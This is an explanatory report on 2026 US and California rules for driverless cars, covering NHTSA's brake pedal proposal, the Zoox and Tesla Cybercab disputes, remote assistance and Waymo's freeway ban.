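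Service brakes are the ones that slow a moving vehicle. When NHTSA issued the standard in 1995, every car had a driver, and the sentence merely described how cars worked. Once software could drive, the same sentence also meant that a car had to give somebody on board a way to brake, even if nobody on board was driving. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the foot control requirement only for vehicles that no human will ever drive.

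### Can software be the driver?

Google was the first to raise the problem, when it asked NHTSA how standards written for drivers would apply to a small car it was developing, which had no steering wheel or pedals. In February 2016 the agency's chief counsel replied that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in Google's design was the software.

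This answer helped with some requirements. If a standard says that the driver must receive certain information, a maker could in principle send it to the software, although NHTSA would still need a way to check. It didn't help with the brakes, because the standard requires a "foot control" and NHTSA concluded that it could not stretch those words to cover an electronic command. Google would therefore need an exemption or a new rule. Google had also argued that controls could make its car more dangerous, because passengers might try to overrule the software, and NHTSA used a similar argument ten years later.

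In 2019 the agency asked the public how it should remove such obstacles. Its notice, NHTSA (2019), gave the brake pedal requirement as the first example. It also listed six ways to test a car without human controls, including pre-programmed test runs, commands from outside the car, simulation, and tests on a substitute vehicle that has those controls.

In March 2022, NHTSA issued a rule on crash protection in cars without a steering wheel. Removing the wheel also removes its airbag, and a child may sit where the driver used to. NHTSA therefore treated the left front seat in these cars as a passenger seat, with the same protection. The rule did not change the braking standard, but it defined "manually operated driving controls", a term that later proposals depend on. These are controls that let an occupant steer the vehicle or manage its speed continuously, in real time.

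Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, calls this definition the "linchpin" of the current changes. The definition replaces the difficult question of who the driver is with one that an inspector can answer by looking inside the car. NHTSA (2026) used it in a March proposal to let vehicles without such controls omit the display showing the selected gear. The brake proposal followed three months later.

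### What the proposal would change

Under the proposal, the requirements depend on whether a vehicle has manual driving controls, not on how well it drives itself. Waymo's robotaxis are mostly adapted from ordinary cars and keep their steering wheels and pedals, so they would still have to meet the existing rules even when the driver's seat is empty.

| Requirement | Vehicle with manual driving controls | Vehicle without them |
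|---|---|---|
| What applies the service brakes | Foot control | On-board system |
| What applies the parking brake | Hand or foot control | On-board system |
| Where the stopping distance starts | Foot applies force to the pedal | System sends the braking command |
| Longest stop from 100 km/h, cold brakes | 70 m | 70 m |
| Longest stop from 100 km/h, hot brakes (better of two) | 89 m | 89 m |
| Who must be able to see the brake warning light | Driver | People in every seat |

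The requirement for an on-board system rules out a car that depends on somebody elsewhere to brake. In its comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) quotes the proposal as excluding a system in which the braking signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle". A car that brakes by itself could therefore also accept a braking command from outside. An article in Automotive Testing Technology International overstates the rule when it describes external commands as strictly precluded.

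This is a sensible minimum. If a braking command sent over a phone network arrives half a second late, a vehicle moving at 100 km/h travels another 14 m before it starts to brake. If the command never arrives, the vehicle does not stop.

The new starting point matters for a similar reason. In a car without a pedal, the ADS sends an electronic command to an actuator, a device that turns the command into physical pressure on the brakes. The stopping distance is measured from the moment the command is sent, according to another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If measurement started only when the actuator moved, a slow connection inside the car wouldn't add to the measured distance. Under the proposal, each tenth of a second of delay uses up 2.8 m of the 70 m allowed.

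The 70 m limit comes from a formula in the standard, where V is the test speed in km/h:

S = 0.10·V + 0.0060·V²

This formula has the same two parts as the general formula for stopping distance. The first term allows about 0.36 seconds at full speed while the brakes build up, and the second corresponds to steady braking at 6.4 m/s². Neither term includes reaction time. The limit for hot brakes is looser because brakes fade, or lose some of their grip, after repeated hard use.

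Even with the same stopping distances, the tests would differ in how the brakes are applied. The existing test limits the force on the pedal to 500 newtons, so that a driver of ordinary strength can stop the car. Software has no obvious equivalent to this limit, and NHTSA would let each maker specify the input. Ganesh Shete, a compliance specialist, writes in Automotive Testing Technology International that the industry hasn't agreed which electronic signal corresponds to a driver's panic stop. Independent laboratories would also need the maker's private signal codes to run the test.

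Shete raises a further problem with hot brakes. An automated system that detects the car slowing too little will increase the brake pressure by itself, and the proposal leaves open whether this correction should be on during the test. Testing both ways would be better. Leaving the correction on seems more realistic, since it would also be on in traffic, but it could hide weak brakes until the pressure reached its limit.

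NHTSA provisionally thinks passengers need to know about a brake fault to decide whether and how to use the vehicle, so the warning light would have to be visible from every seat. The agency also asked whether a phone notification or a message in the car would work better. A warned passenger can do little except refuse to get in or ask to get out. It would help more if the car could not set off, or if the operator took it out of service.

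The proposal would drop the requirement that the parking brake work by friction, so a manufacturer could use a mechanical lock in the drivetrain instead. This change would apply to ordinary cars too. The brake must still hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing up or down. An electric motor may apply the brake, but the brake must stay engaged by purely mechanical means.

### Able to stop, but will it?

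The braking standard tests whether a car can stop after a braking command, whether or not the car has a pedal, but not whether the software will issue that command. A car that took three seconds to recognise a pedestrian could still pass, even though at 100 km/h it would travel 83 m before the official stopping distance began.

The Uber car in Tempe, for example, had good brakes, but its software didn't apply them in time. At the 9 m/s² deceleration that police measured there, and with the same 0.36 seconds for the brakes to build up, the car would have stopped from 100 km/h in about 53 m, well within the limit.

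According to Sidley, NHTSA acknowledges that the proposal doesn't address whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". The agency says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that it is separately developing performance requirements for automated vehicles in real-world driving, which it calls national competency standards. It has also begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers of these vehicles since 2017.

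Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, expects the agency to develop the first of these standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Until then, the agency would rely mainly on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

Writing such a standard is hard because American law requires it to be objective, so that a maker and the regulator who run the same test get the same result. A stopping distance limit of 70 m from 100 km/h easily meets that requirement, but a rule that a car must brake in time for pedestrians would meet it only if NHTSA also specified the pedestrian's speed, path, clothing and lighting. A developer who knew those details could then tune the software to pass the test without making it much better at avoiding pedestrians in other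 conditions. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing a range for each condition and choosing the exact values on the day of the test.

On the day NHTSA published the brake proposal, it also withdrew its plan for the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), which might have given it more information about how the software behaves. NHTSA had proposed the voluntary programme in January 2025 (Crowell & Moring mistakenly gives January 2026). Participating companies would have reported data to NHTSA, which would have made some of it public, and they might have received exemptions from federal standards in return. Independent assessors would have reviewed the companies' safety work.

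The agency withdrew AV STEP because it expected few companies to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had warned that the reporting would outweigh the benefits for most of them. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and how the programme would fit with state rules. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted participation to be compulsory.

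NHTSA is right that a voluntary programme without volunteers achieves nothing, but that is equally a reason for the compulsory version. Companies are unlikely to volunteer for public reporting when they can operate without it, and their reluctance doesn't show that the data would have been useless. NHTSA still requires companies to report certain crashes, but those reports provide little information about how often a car nearly failed to brake.

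### A pedal within a passenger's reach

A brake pedal would let any passenger in a driverless car override the ADS, by accident or on purpose, and NHTSA considers this a potential hazard. Suppose a child stamps on the pedal at 50 km/h and the car brakes at 8 m/s². A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs a gap of about 23 m to avoid a collision, and many drivers in city traffic leave less.

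Today's robotaxis give little idea of how often this would happen. Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. The pedals in its cars are in front of a driver's seat that passengers must leave empty. A company can't easily keep a pedal away from passengers in a car without a driver's seat, such as the robotaxi made by Amazon-owned Zoox. It has two rows of seats facing each other, so any pedal would be at a passenger's feet.

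Opponents argue that removing the controls also removes a fallback for when the automation fails. NHTSA (2026) extended the public comment period from 27 July to 26 August after a request from the law firm Varnum.

AAMVA represents the officials who license drivers and enforce vehicle laws in the United States and Canada. It asks NHTSA to keep manual brakes for emergencies and to give them priority over the automated ones. It is particularly concerned about police officers and firefighters, who have traditionally been able to get into a car and operate it by hand.

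The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, wants NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and set enforceable standards for automated driving first. The federation has jobs to protect, and it argues that services such as public transport will always need a human operator on board. But its evidence comes from a letter that NHTSA's Morrison sent to developers on 8 July 2026, which described driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

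These incidents are a good reason to test the software before more driverless cars go into service, but a weaker reason to keep the brake pedal. A firefighter in the road can't reach a pedal inside a car that is driving towards the hoses. Moving a car that has stopped in front of an ambulance takes steering and power as well as brakes. A way to release the parking brake from outside might be more useful, since a brake that holds mechanically will stay on if the car loses power.

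Passengers would also be a poor fallback against sudden dangers. Uber paid and trained Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road, and she still looked up only about a second before the crash. A robotaxi passenger has no duty to watch, and half the seats in a Zoox face backwards. By the time a passenger has noticed a pedestrian, realised that the car isn't slowing and found the pedal, the car will usually have braked or hit the pedestrian.

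A passenger could do more about dangers that develop slowly. Someone in a car travelling at 40 km/h who sees flood water 100 m ahead has nine seconds to act, which is enough time to press a stop button. The button could make the car slow gently and pull over, without the risk of a sudden stop in traffic. Under the 2022 definition, it would not appear to count as a driving control, because passengers can't use it to manage the car's speed continuously, so a maker could fit one and still leave out the brake pedal.

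However, a stop button only sends a request to the same software that may be making the mistake. The car might not respond, or might drive on into the water while searching for a convenient place to stop. Sidley reports that NHTSA is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to stop a car or how the car should respond. The agency intends to address problems through its defect powers for now and through performance standards later.

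The strongest point in AAMVA's comments is its request for firm rules on passenger stop controls before the brake pedal is removed. Passengers who use different companies' robotaxis should find a stop control that looks and works the same in each. NHTSA could require such a control, and set how soon the car must begin to slow after a passenger uses it, without waiting for a complete standard on automated driving.

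### Zoox and the exemption route

Until the agency changes the rule, a company that wants to leave out the pedal legally needs an exemption. For an automated vehicle, the general procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The company tells NHTSA which standards its vehicle doesn't meet.
2. It argues that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets them, and that an exemption is in the public interest.
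3. NHTSA invites public comments, decides, and may attach conditions.
4. An approved company may put up to 2,500 exempted vehicles into service in any 12 months, normally for two years.

A separate programme covers research and demonstrations. In 2025 NHTSA opened it to vehicles built in the United States and simplified the general procedure.

In 2022 Zoox certified that its robotaxi, which has no brake pedal, already met the federal standards, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation, and after about two years of stalemate Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. In August 2025 it received one for demonstrations, which let it carry passengers free of charge in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

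On 29 July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox a commercial exemption, the first for a robotaxi without human controls. Morrison told Reuters that it covered up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, gives a total of 2,500 for the two years. Morrison's figure fits the annual limit in the law. Zoox had only 105 vehicles at the time, so neither limit will restrict it soon, but Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year eventually. Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge for rides.

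Under the exemption, Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must publish maps of where they operate, base all its remote operators in the United States, and report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA can change these conditions or withdraw the exemption if serious problems appear.

Morrison said that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements" of a vehicle that meets the standards, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving software, which operates the brakes, worked properly. There was some reason for this caution, because after Morrison's letter of 8 July, Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles to update software that might fail to detect heavy smoke.

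### Tesla's claim that the Cybercab already complies

Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, meets every federal standard without an exemption, a position that Zoox gave up. Tesla began commercial rides in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation of the certification the next day. The investigation covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026).

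On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. The agency asked how a car without a pedal meets the requirement for a foot control. It also asked about mirrors, and about turn signals, which must cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns back. Another question was whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Removing them afterwards could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

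Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. In its one-sentence public reply, Tesla said that the whole file is confidential, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

Tesla's legal argument is therefore unknown. The company may have decided that a requirement about a driver's foot can't apply to a car without a driver, and NHTSA says it will examine whether Tesla treated some standards as inapplicable. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the 2016 letter, in which the agency accepted that software could be the driver but still insisted on the foot control. NHTSA's proposal to remove the requirement also counts against that reading, because the agency would have little need to remove a requirement that didn't apply.

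The rule may change before the dispute is settled. In September NHTSA said it hoped to finish the brake rule and several related ones "in the coming months", and that the existing standards remained in force until then. The Next Web reported the change was likely before the end of 2026. A final rule would make new Cybercabs legal as far as the pedal is concerned, though Tesla could still face enforcement action over those it had already built.

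It would matter more for NHTSA's control over driverless cars. The pedal requirement does not regulate how well software drives, but it has forced companies that want to remove the controls to ask permission, which let the agency limit Zoox's fleet and demand maps and extra reports. Tesla accepts no such limit or conditions for the Cybercab. NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it has rewritten this standard and the others that assume a driver. The agency would then lose the chance to attach conditions to those exemptions.

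NHTSA could avoid that gap by applying the most useful of Zoox's conditions, such as reporting inappropriate stops, to every vehicle without manual controls. Waymo's cars kept their pedals, so they have never needed an exemption or faced those conditions. A rule based on how a vehicle drives would cover them too.

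## California: staff on board, remote help and closed freeways

Waymo's robotaxis have a brake pedal, but the driver's seat is usually empty. NHTSA regulates the pedal, while each state decides whether someone must be there to use it. California decides this in stages, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each.

### Three permits

The California DMV adopted its current rules in April 2026. The table gives the main conditions for cars, from its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

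| Permit | Who is in the driver's seat | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | Earlier tests under controlled conditions; $5 million to cover damages |
| Driverless testing | Nobody is required | 50,000 miles with a test driver; a Level 4 or 5 system; a monitored communication link; a plan for police and firefighters |
| Deployment | Nobody is required | Another 50,000 miles of driverless testing; proof that satisfies the DMV |

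A company can't charge passengers during testing. A robotaxi service must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission.

At every stage, the company must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV must rely largely on its own judgement when deciding whether a car can operate without a driver on board.

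The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. A car that drove 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true rate of one crash per 17,000 miles, far worse than an ordinary driver's. That distance is enough to reveal common faults, but the evidence that the car can handle rare dangers has to come from the safety case.

When a test driver is on board, they are the main safeguard and must be able to take over immediately. They need a good driving record, with no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years, and training that includes recovering from dangerous situations. These rules deal with skill more than attention. They don't require a camera that checks where the driver is looking or a second person in the car, both of which Uber introduced after the Tempe crash.

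A permit to test without a driver also covers only the conditions it lists. A company that wants its driverless test cars to use a new type of road, or to raise their top speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), must apply again and first drive 25,000 miles with a test driver. This is sensible, because a car that can handle city streets may not be able to handle freeways. But the speed threshold is generous, because a company can raise the top speed from 30 to 45 mph without a new application, which more than doubles the braking distance.

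### Why driver assistance needs no permit

California counts a vehicle as autonomous only if it can operate at Level 3 or above, or if its maker designed it to. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so it needs no permit and its user needs only an ordinary licence. The same was true when Tesla began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, with a person in the driver's seat using FSD.

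Oddly, someone who supervises a Level 4 test car must have training and a good driving record, while almost anyone can supervise FSD, a Level 2 system, on the same street. The law treats them differently because the Level 2 user is responsible for the driving, but both have much the same task and can lose concentration in the same way.

Without the reference to the maker's goal, a company could put a person in an unfinished driverless car and call it driver assistance. Uber tried something similar in San Francisco in December 2016, arguing that its cars needed no permit because people were monitoring them. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Under the current rules, having a monitor on board doesn't change a test car's status. The DMV can use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage to judge what a company is building.

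### Should a driverless truck carry a person?

Until April 2026 California didn't allow autonomous vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) on its roads. The new rules let heavy trucks go through the same three stages as lighter vehicles, but require ten times the mileage. Heavy trucks need a million miles before deployment, at least 200,000 of them in California. They may operate only on specified routes suited to their size and weight. The rules still exclude household removals, oversize loads and bulk liquids.

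The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had long tried to keep a person on board. The state legislature passed AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, which would have required a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, saying the DMV already had the power to regulate these trucks.

In August 2026 the union's California branch sued the DMV to have the truck rules repealed. Its safety argument is that these trucks weigh up to 16 times as much as a robotaxi and travel at highway speeds (Teamsters, 2026). At the same speed, a truck 16 times as heavy has 16 times the kinetic energy, which makes each mistake more dangerous. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before deployment, but it doesn't show that a person on board would catch the mistakes. An operator would spend hours on the freeway with nothing to do, in conditions close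 to those in which the Leeds drivers watched DVDs. The operator would probably be more useful after a breakdown, when somebody has to put out warning triangles or talk to the police.

The union also wants to protect jobs. In 2023 one of its leaders, Lindsay Dougherty, told a rally that California had 500,000 commercial truck drivers and that "if we lose this, we're never getting them back" (Fortune, 2023). According to the lawsuit, driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers (Missoula Current).

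Driverless trucks appeal to the industry mainly because software doesn't need rest. Industry representatives told ABC7 News that a driverless truck could run nearly 24 hours a day (*Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). Federal rules generally let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. California applies these limits to test drivers even when the software is driving. If they also applied to a permanent operator, the truck would have to stop whenever its operator needed to rest, unless it carried two. Requiring an operator would therefore remove much of the reason to automate the truck. It might also prevent a safety benefit, since tired drivers cause crashes.

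The lawsuit is largely about procedure. The DMV used a shorter process meant for rules with an economic effect of less than $50 million in their first year. The Teamsters say companies will spend hundreds of millions, and they object to the DMV's estimate that heavy autonomous vehicles would eliminate no jobs. That estimate is more plausible for the first year than for the long run, because trucks must complete their testing first. The test mileage alone wouldn't take long, though, since twenty trucks driving 500 miles a day would cover a million miles in 100 days.

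A court could strike down the rules because of a flawed economic study, without deciding whether the trucks are safe. The DMV is still processing permit applications, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules*.

### Answering the car's questions from a distance

Cars without a driver on board still get some human help, and California distinguishes two kinds. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, or tells it to stop, while the software keeps driving. A remote driver steers, accelerates or brakes in real time. Remote drivers need a permit from the DMV and a good driving record, whereas remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence.

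Waymo relies on remote assistance. If a car cannot determine how to proceed, for example because cones block its lane, it sends a question and live video to a member of staff. That person can answer the question, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path. The answer is advice, and the car can reject a path that its software rates as unsafe. The assistants have no steering wheel or pedals to drive the car with.

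This arrangement works for questions that can wait, but it cannot provide emergency braking. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the assistant, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 28 m before it began braking and, slowing at 7 m/s², would need about 42 m in total to stop. A car that reacts by itself in 0.3 seconds would need 18 m.

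Most of that delay is human reaction time, which a fast network wouldn't remove. The network adds a less predictable risk, because the car travels another 28 m if the video freezes for two seconds. California therefore requires companies to report their average and maximum delays, monitor the link continuously and explain what the car will do if the link fails.

The assistant would also have to be watching the car already. Waymo told Senator Markey in early 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They can't follow every journey, so they rely on the car to detect when it needs help. California requires staff to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 m in that time.

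A remote assistant can give a wrong answer even when the car can wait for one. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, prompted a remote assistant to say whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. The assistant wrongly said no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Remote help, like the green-light confirmation in Tesla's 2020 feature, is useful only if the person looks carefully before answering.

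### A stop control in Texas and an approval in Germany

Tesla used a different arrangement when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, putting an employee in the front passenger seat. The employee had a control for stopping the car, but no pedals or steering wheel within normal reach. Tesla later put staff in the driver's seat for trips on faster roads, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee on board.

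The passenger-seat employee avoids the network delay and can see the whole road. But the stop control can only stop the car, not steer it round a cyclist or accelerate it out of a junction, and how much it helps in an emergency depends on how hard it makes the car brake. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 35 m, including the distance it travels during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. At 3 m/s², it needs 53 m.

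California wouldn't accept this person as a test driver, because its rules require the test driver to sit in the driver's seat. The company would need a driverless testing permit, even with an employee on board. This rule is reasonable, since the employee can't do most of what a driver can.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a person who oversees the vehicle from outside. The supervisor doesn't have to watch it all the time. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it works as follows:

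1. The car puts itself in a safe state, normally by stopping.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.
4. The car checks the approved manoeuvre and refuses to carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

This is a remote confirmation requirement. Network delay matters little here because the car is waiting in a safe state. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving, after which the car brings itself to a safe stop.

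The table compares these roles.

| Person | Location | What the person can do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California test driver | Driver's seat | Steer, accelerate and brake | The car carries on |
| Tesla's passenger-seat employee | Front passenger seat | Stop the car | The car carries on |
| Remote driver | Elsewhere | Steer, accelerate and brake over a network | The car needs its own way to stop |
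| Waymo's remote assistant | Elsewhere | Answer questions and suggest a path | The car waits or finds its own way |
| German technical supervisor | Elsewhere | Approve a manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving | The car stays in its safe state |

### What the crash figures can show

The largest body of evidence about cars with nobody at the wheel comes from Waymo. In a 2026 analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

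Waymo has an interest in these results, and the size of the difference depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with. But a difference of 82% over that distance is too large to be chance, and the comparison would have to be badly wrong to explain all of it. There is much less evidence on deaths, because American drivers are involved in only a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to about three deaths.

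Tesla's record with staff on board looks much worse. By mid-January 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis. Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, almost all with an employee on board. That is about one crash per 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000.

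This comparison doesn't show that the employees made the cars less safe. The two companies use different software and sensors in different cities, and Tesla's 14 crashes include minor ones, while Waymo's 82% refers to injuries. Above all, companies keep people on board when they don't yet trust the software, so supervised cars would tend to crash more even if supervision helped.

The crash count also leaves out the crashes the employee prevented. For example, with invented numbers, if the software would have crashed 30 times and the employee prevented 16 of those crashes by stopping the car, the record would show 14. A fair test would run the same software on the same routes with and without a person, and count near misses as well as crashes. Running it without a person would be hard to justify unless the software were already safe enough to drive alone.

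California's new reporting rules may help a little. Each month, companies that test with a driver must report every time the driver took over because of a system failure, even if a simulation suggests that the car would not have crashed. The reports would show how often the software needs a person, but not how often the person fails to act.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't hurt anyone. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had installed a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

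### The freeway ban

Waymo cars had a similar problem in May 2026, when they drove into construction zones on California freeways and the DMV imposed restrictions. Some of the cars had passed signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides, filed a recall in June and resumed the rides later in the year.

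The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

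On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active work zones, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. Under the DMV's rules, a hazard is imminent if somebody is substantially likely to be severely injured before an investigation can finish. The DMV could therefore act even though Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

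The ban covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV limited where the robotaxis may go, but it left the service on city streets alone and didn't order Waymo to put drivers back in the cars. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter reports that it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so in practice a person is back in the driver's seat on the one type of road where the software has proved unreliable.

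Restricting which roads the cars could use was probably better than requiring a driver for every freeway trip, because it protects road workers without relying on the software or on anyone's attention. A driver would usually notice a row of cones in time, but only if they were still watching the road after hundreds of uneventful trips. Remote assistance would have solved the problem only if the car detected that it needed help.

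The ban could also lead to more crashes if Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall, because some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver instead. Waymo's 82% figure doesn't measure freeway safety separately, since it covers all the company's driving, most of which has been on city streets. The danger to road workers also differs from ordinary crash risk. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a fault that sends one car into a closed lane can send others after it, as happened near Burlingame.

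In emergencies, the rules let local officials tell companies to keep their cars out of an area, and the companies must pass the order to their fleets within two minutes. A similar system for planned roadworks might have prevented some of the November incidents. But it would depend on accurate notice of every closure, and a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels more than two miles in two minutes. Cars would therefore still need to recognise cones and closed lanes by themselves.

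To return to the freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its cars. As of 30 November, the only remedy was to keep them off freeways while the company worked on a permanent fix.
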